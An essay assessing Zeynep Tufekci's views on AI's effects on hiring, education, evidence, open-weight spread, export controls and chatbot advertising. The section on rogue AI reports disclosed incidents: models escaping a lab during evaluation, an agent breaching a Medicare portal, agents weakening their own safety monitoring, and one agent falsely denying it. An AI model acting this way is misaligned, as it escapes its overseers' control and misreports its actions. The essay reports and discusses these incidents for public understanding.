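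In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what employers actually did after the same site launched an AI cover-letter tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. This is the change of filter that Tufekci predicts, except that employers relied more on track records rather than famous universities, and it may favour established workers over newcomers. Reputation may also be a bad filter, because in Galdin and Silbert's estimates the characteristics that employers can see, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. However, Cui and colleagues' preliminary results show no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages.

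So she is right about the mechanism, and the harm in this market looks modest. It could be worse for school leavers or university applicants, who have no customer ratings to rely on instead.

### From essays to videos

Unlike an employer reading a cover letter, a teacher cares whether the writer benefits from writing it. Essays give students practice as well as showing what they can do, and a new way of ranking students would not replace that practice.

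Tufekci made this point within weeks of ChatGPT's release, though more hopefully than she does now. In *What Would Plato Say About ChatGPT?*, she recalled Plato's complaint that writing would give people "the show of wisdom without the reality". She thought ChatGPT could do the same to anyone who didn't already know the answer. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had already banned ChatGPT's answers because too many were nonsense that was hard to spot. But she thought Plato had been wrong to treat memory as a goal rather than a means to better arguments, and that resisting ChatGPT would repeat his mistake.

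Her remedy was the "flipped" classroom, in which students do their research at home, with ChatGPT if they like, then check the results and write the essay in class with a teacher's help. She compared this to letting advanced mathematics students use calculators. Flipped classrooms need more teachers, so she feared that pupils at poorer schools would hand in AI essays and learn little. She also expected some schools to buy surveillance software that would wrongly flag some students as cheating. The column still ends with lines about progress, which the Berkman Klein Center quotes. She wrote that societies had answered mechanisation with a safety net, a shorter working week and a minimum wage, and that new policies could let people live "with dignity" even when their skills were out of date.

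Three years later she told the radiologists that with school essays "the pain is the point". In March 2026 she compared relying on AI too early to training for a marathon on rollerblades, according to Elon News Network's *Sociologist warns Elon students about AI's social impact during Baird Lecture* (2026). You may finish sooner, but you don't build the muscles. She always thought the process mattered more than the essay, but she now sounds much more like Plato. The surveillance has arrived too. She says some classes require students to write on camera. Her original remedy, having students write in front of a teacher, still seems better. It restores both the evidence of students' own work and the practice of writing, and it mostly takes teachers' time.

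Trust in video is harder to restore. In August 2025 the television host Chris Cuomo shared a clip of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez denouncing a jeans advertisement in Congress. It was a deepfake, and she told him to use his critical thinking skills. Tufekci (2025), in *The AOC deepfake was terrible. The proposed solution is delusional*, replied that such skills would soon be useless, because fakers have them too. They can generate many videos, look for glitches and release the best one. People trusted video because it was hard to fake. Without that trust, someone filmed scratching a neighbour's car can claim that the footage is fake, or produce a clip of somebody else doing it. An innocent person shown in fake footage may struggle to prove that it is fake.

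Her opening example is not a good one. Pfefferkorn noted in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* that the clip carried a prominent label saying AI had generated it, so Cuomo could have learned that by reading it. Later cases support her argument better. When Donald Trump posted a photo of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in handcuffs, journalists hesitated over whether it was real, and the Times found AI detection tools of little help, according to Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust*. But the same article describes the White House press secretary denying that Trump had mixed up Greenland and Iceland, although he had done so on video, and people can make such denials without deepfakes. Tufekci similarly says that deepfakes have done less damage to elections than many people feared because partisans will believe even a crude forgery.

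Tufekci most fears what people will accept in order to have reliable proof again. She worries that governments will install more cameras and write rules of evidence under which courts trust only official footage. "My AI nightmare is less Terminator and more Big Brother," she told the radiologists. In her June 2026 lecture, she also worried about iris scans used to prove that someone is human, which would give a few technology companies billions of biometric records, according to the Fulbright Commission's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026). Cryptography might let people verify a recording without any of these measures.

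She has good evidence that proof is getting weaker, but very little that surveillance will follow. She acknowledges that people could fake photographs long before AI. They could also forge letters, and courts coped with both by asking witnesses where the evidence came from. Asking witnesses is slow and won't help a parent who gets a call in a child's cloned voice, but it is an alternative to surveillance.

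### What did the printing press do?

Tufekci uses the printing press to show how large the danger could be. The Catholic Church expected it to bring more Latin Bibles and more sales of indulgences, certificates that promised relief from punishment for sin. Instead, Martin Luther and his allies printed pamphlets in everyday German, and the church split. In the abstract of her NeurIPS keynote, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she writes that the resulting religious wars killed proportionally more people than "all other major wars and pandemics since combined".

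The first part of the story is well supported. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. He used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to separate the effect of the press from other differences between cities.

The claim about deaths is much weaker, and whether it holds depends on which population she means. Yin recorded her as saying that about a third of Germans died. She may be right if she means Germany alone, since the two world wars together killed perhaps one German in seven. But lower estimates of Germany's losses in the Thirty Years' War, the worst of these conflicts, are nearer a fifth, which makes the comparison close once other wars and epidemics are added. The claim is false for the world as a whole, because the Thirty Years'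 War killed something like 5 to 8 million people, or between 1% and 1.5% of everyone alive, while the Second World War killed about 3%.

The press was also not solely to blame for the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, more than 150 years after Gutenberg started printing. Catholic France fought on the same side as Protestant Sweden, and the historian Peter Wilson argues in *Europe's Tragedy* (2009) that it was not primarily a religious war. Tufekci's abstract places the destruction in the transition and the benefits in the long term, but printing brought both in the 16th century. Jeremiah Dittmar, another economist, found in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) that cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without them.

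The history of the printing press supports the narrower claim that powerful institutions can badly misjudge who will benefit from a technology, but it is little help in estimating how many people AI might kill.

### Is rogue AI a fantasy?

Tufekci's position on superintelligence varies with the occasion. Her lab's summary says that many of the risks of powerful AI "deserve attention", but later contrasts today's urgent problems with "far-fetched future scenarios". In the NeurIPS abstract, she says that good-enough AI could cause chaos long before AGI arrives, if it ever does. In the February 2025 column, she more bluntly told readers to stop "fantasizing about how some future rogue A.I. could attack us" and to think about how companies and governments could use existing AI to entrench their power.

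Most of this argument is that the social damage will come first, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. A person can believe that and still worry a great deal about superintelligence. "Fantasizing" is a stronger word, and it's hard to reconcile with "deserve attention".

At NeurIPS, a man in the audience objected that he and others in the field already knew about Tufekci's concerns over trust and truth. She answered that she mostly heard people in AI talk about mass unemployment or human extinction. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, whose account Ingram quotes, thought both might be correct. In his view, developers work on tangible problems, while imagined ones dominate public discussion, including statements by the most prominent developers.

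Safety researchers would not accept the word "imagined". Their argument starts from a premise that Tufekci shares. In her June 2026 column in the Oman Observer, she calls models "black boxes" that companies can only nudge. Safety researchers add that nobody can check what a model has learned to pursue, that companies are giving these systems longer tasks and more access, and that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being stopped. The more capable the agent becomes, the harder it is for people to notice this behavior and correct it. This argument doesn't require the system to think like a person, so pointing out that AI is not "a human on a chip" does little to answer it. In the June lecture she called AI "a useful toaster" instead, but that description fits poorly with her expectation that it will shake society as printing did.

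By the autumn of 2026 there were real cases of AI systems misbehaving. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped the laboratory during evaluation, according to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI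 suggested this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

None of these was a catastrophe, and METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) gives Tufekci some support. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". So she was probably right that existing AI was not about to destroy anyone, but that becomes less reassuring as models improve. "Fantasizing" was too dismissive in 2025 and is plainly wrong now.

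The two sets of fears compete for newspaper space and politicians' time, and Tufekci is entitled to complain if extinction gets most of both. But fear of one can also help people who worry about the other. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that almost everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, doesn't believe AI will do this, but thinks the idea may strengthen the movement against big technology companies, whose present conduct he already considers bad.

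The fears also overlap more than she allows. Although the agents in OpenAI's cases were not superintelligent, they were good enough to be useful and had access to real systems, which is all her theory requires for trouble. The agent that denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring also fits her list of broken proofs, since people who rely on an agent's account of its own work need a way to tell whether that account is true.

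## What does she want companies and governments to do?

In the February 2025 column that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted, Tufekci wrote that the United States could never have kept AI to itself, and that it should stop trying and prepare for the consequences. The column followed the January release of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek said it had spent far less on training than its rivals. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and people began arguing about whether DeepSeek had broken export rules or copied OpenAI, which Tufekci thought was the wrong argument.

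### Uranium and USB sticks

In the column, Tufekci argues that the approach governments took to nuclear weapons fails for AI. They restricted enriched uranium, watched certain scientists and inspected laboratories, and she accepts that this clearly slowed the bomb's spread. But only a few specialists could have developed a bomb, whereas the core idea behind today's AI dates from the 1940s and people all over the world have the expertise to use it. Every bomb also needs its own fissile material, while a trained model is a file. Its weights are expensive to produce, but some models fit on a USB stick, and anyone can copy them and build on them.

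The first reason is weak, because a technology can rest on old ideas and still depend on something scarce. Physicists in many countries knew about nuclear fission by 1939, but most governments lacked enriched uranium. For AI, advanced chips are a fair equivalent. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) explains that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine costs over $100 million, and the Netherlands has blocked their sale to China under American pressure.

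Her second reason is much better. If one company trains a powerful model and publishes the weights, how well a government controlled everyone else no longer matters. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

But copying a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a laptop can run. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot itself had to stop taking new subscribers within days because it was short of chips. Smaller models fit her description better. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on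 a consumer graphics card trail the best AI by a year or less.

### Did the chip controls fail?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had drawn the opposite lesson from DeepSeek that January. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, was by his generous estimate twofold behind American models from about a year earlier. Together, those two factors meant that a model costing an eighth as much would have been normal progress. The famous $6 million covered only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, so it had hardly shown that a company could do without them.

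Amodei did not expect cheaper training to reduce demand for chips, because companies would spend the savings on better models. He thought AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would need millions of chips and might arrive in 2026 or 2027. A smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. On this view, export controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China.

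This is a good answer to Tufekci's use of DeepSeek as proof, though it comes from a competitor and put off the real test. The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

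The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, and there may be many of them. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testified to the US Senate in favour of stricter controls. He cited an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Chinese firms could also rent chips in foreign data centres. The controls therefore created a shortage and a large trade in evading them.

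The controls did much less to hold back Chinese models, at least at first. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality", although they may have made it harder to serve large numbers of users. A year later, Kimi K3 beat the top American models on some benchmarks.

How Moonshot managed that is in dispute. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes the tension that followed. If Kratsios is right, K3 is evidence that the controls leaked, but it offers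 little evidence of what Chinese companies could do if the controls worked.

Tufekci's claim that "whatever DeepSeek did, it, and others, can keep doing it" now looks too confident. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power abroad. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. These details come from unnamed people, and Chinese companies have an obvious interest in blaming Washington for delays, but the report suggests that an American lab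 can make copying harder.

Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models about three or four times its size. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) had predicted this kind of response, arguing that Chinese engineers were learning to use chips more efficiently because chips were scarce, and that this might even speed up their progress. Export controls can't explain the whole gap between the two countries, because spending matters too. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

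### What a few months are worth

The best way to test Tufekci's claim about spread is to measure how long the public waits for open weights as good as companies' closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's benchmark score and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it was released. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

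Other measures give longer lags. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot practise on. It also found the smallest lag around the release of R1. If so, Tufekci wrote her column at an unusually good time for her argument, although Kimi K3 later came closer than R1 had on Raschka's index.

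None of these lags measures the effect of export controls. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind even though Amazon is free to buy Nvidia's chips. The comparisons also leave out the leading companies' unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger.

Nobody has prevented powerful AI from spreading, as Tufekci correctly expected, but she doesn't distinguish preventing its spread from delaying it. It does spread after a delay, which is useful if somebody acts in that time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this case in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The paper treats that period as time for defenders to use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones that have no safeguards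 and can't be withdrawn once their weights are released.

The country would need this time to follow her own advice. She wants it to "harden our networked infrastructure" rather than only regulate exports, which would also protect it from ordinary hackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. One remedy is to deliver updates faster, which a browser company can probably do in weeks but a hospital with ten-year-old equipment can't.

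The Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries have since urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agreed with them that "the genie is out of the bottle", an image Tufekci also uses. She was early on this, and the advice is good, but it doesn't replace slowing the spread, because every extra month makes hardening more likely to succeed.

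### Are the warnings self-serving?

Tufekci calls containment a "self-serving fiction" that the industry pushed on "out-of-touch leaders" so that the government would restrict its competitors. OpenAI warned that AI might threaten humanity and kept its weights secret, which also protected its investment. In *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, Tufekci recalls that, according to his deputy chief of staff, Joe Biden became more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film. She also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund before the two men announced a vast computing project.

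Sarah Myers West makes this complaint more precisely in the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*. She points out that OpenAI asks for regulation of artificial general intelligence, or of models above some threshold, which leaves out everything it already sells. The pattern continued in November 2026, when Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic had been circulating a bill in Congress that safety advocates considered weaker than the main existing bill, and that would have overridden some state laws.

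But "the industry" was divided. Nvidia, which loses sales under export controls, opposed them loudly. The Biden administration did not try to restrict every model, either. In July 2024 its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, recommended monitoring open-weight models for risks but did not support restricting them at that time. The column treats chip controls, safety rules and corporate secrecy as a single policy, though they had different supporters.

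The events of late 2026 also fit poorly with her explanation, because a firm that invented dangers only to hold back its rivals would have little reason to delay its own models. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic had filed to go public only a month before the announcement, and a company at that stage would normally want to show investors more products.

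The sacrifice may be small, though, and may bring the company goodwill. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Near the end of the column, Tufekci writes that the interests of a few large companies "aren't good proxies" for those of the public. This is a stronger argument than her accusation about motives because it holds even if every executive is sincere.

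### When the chatbot carries advertisements

Advertising is her clearest example of those interests diverging. Her AI and Society Lab at Princeton writes in its research summary that the debate about AI alignment "misses the big one", the arrival of the engagement model in chatbots. Besides advertisements, a company could earn money from shopping recommendations, commissions on sales and sponsored answers. Flattery and companionship would keep people talking to the chatbot, and the company could sell the resulting trust to "the highest bidder or strongest government".

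She worries that such a chatbot might be perfectly aligned with its owner's wishes. Grok's altered instructions had already shown how easily an owner can influence millions of conversations. Alignment researchers have studied flattery for years under the name sycophancy, so it is unfair to say they miss the problem, but they have mostly treated it as a flaw in training and paid less attention to who profits from it.

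OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and the test began on 9 February with American adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. It also said it would not sell conversations to advertisers or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. In December 2025, Meta had begun using people's conversations with its assistant to choose their advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements.

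OpenAI's promises cover most of the dangers on the lab's list, but not the pressure to change those promises later. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the plan, made this point in a Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit* (2026). She expected the first advertisements to follow the rules but worried about later ones. Tufekci had earlier made the same argument about YouTube, that a business model outlasts good intentions.

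Each step has some experimental support. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang et al., 2024), 179 people used a chatbot with no advertisements, labelled ones, or unlabelled ones woven into its answers. People struggled to notice the unlabelled advertising and rated those answers more highly, but considered the practice manipulative once they knew about it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that people trusted flattering answers more and were keener to use the chatbot again. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion tended to make them less accurate.

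None of these experiments measured ChatGPT's actual advertisements, which appear outside its answers. A chatbot can also become flattering without advertising. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it made ChatGPT absurdly flattering, and the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A company that sells subscriptions also has a financial reason to keep its customers pleased. A better reason than flattery to single out advertising is that it adds a third party who pays to change what the user does.

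### Rules, panels and resilience

The lab's summary proposes no rule against any of this. The DeepSeek column doesn't propose rules either. In it, she asks how companies and governments could entrench their power with AI, who will be left behind, which rights are at risk and which institutions need rebuilding. These are good questions, but they aren't proposals a legislator could vote on. Even when she suggests hardening the networks, she doesn't say who should do it or who should pay.

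She has been far more specific about privacy. In a Times column of January 2018, *The Latest Data Privacy Debacle*, she compared privacy to clean air and safe drinking water, which people cannot protect through individual choices. That April, in *We Already Know How to Protect Ourselves From Facebook*, she set out what a law should contain. Companies would need clear, opt-in consent to collect personal data. People could see everything a company held on them, including what its software had inferred. Companies could use the data only for listed purposes and for a limited time, and the law would regulate the use of aggregated data.

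These rules would suit chatbots rather well. A limit on the purposes data can be used for could stop a company from using a conversation about someone's divorce to choose their advertisements, and the right to see inferences would let people check what the company had concluded about them. The rules would do less to limit flattery, because a regulator would probably have to inspect what a company rewards its models for.

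Her other concrete proposal is a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to study the benefits and harms of digital technology. She called for it in Nature in May 2023, with Joseph Bak-Coleman, Carl Bergstrom and three others. The IPCC assesses published research and doesn't make laws or run its own experiments. Governments approve its summaries, which makes the findings harder for them to dismiss later.

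Several bodies now do part of this job. The International Panel on the Information Environment, an independent organisation of scientists, started work the same month. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led an International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. The closest match is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel must produce reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

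That vote shows one limit of the model, since most of the leading AI companies are American. The other limit is access to evidence. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without asking an oil company, but the best evidence on how chatbots affect people is in the companies' own records. Without a legal right to see those records, a panel can summarise only what companies publish and what outsiders find out, as happened with YouTube.

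Tufekci's closest allies on preparation are probably the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argued that AI is transformative in the way electricity was. They also opposed confining powerful models to a few companies, partly because that would leave society with single points of failure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and urge institutional reform.

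Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan differ from Tufekci on timing. They expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is usually slowly, and that would leave years for reform. But the damage Tufekci worries about most can happen before organisations adapt. A job applicant can start using a chatbot tonight, and a scammer can start cloning a grandchild's voice, while the employer and the bank may take years to find a new way of checking. If she is right, resilience needs deadlines and budgets much sooner than their account implies, and her own columns have not yet proposed any.
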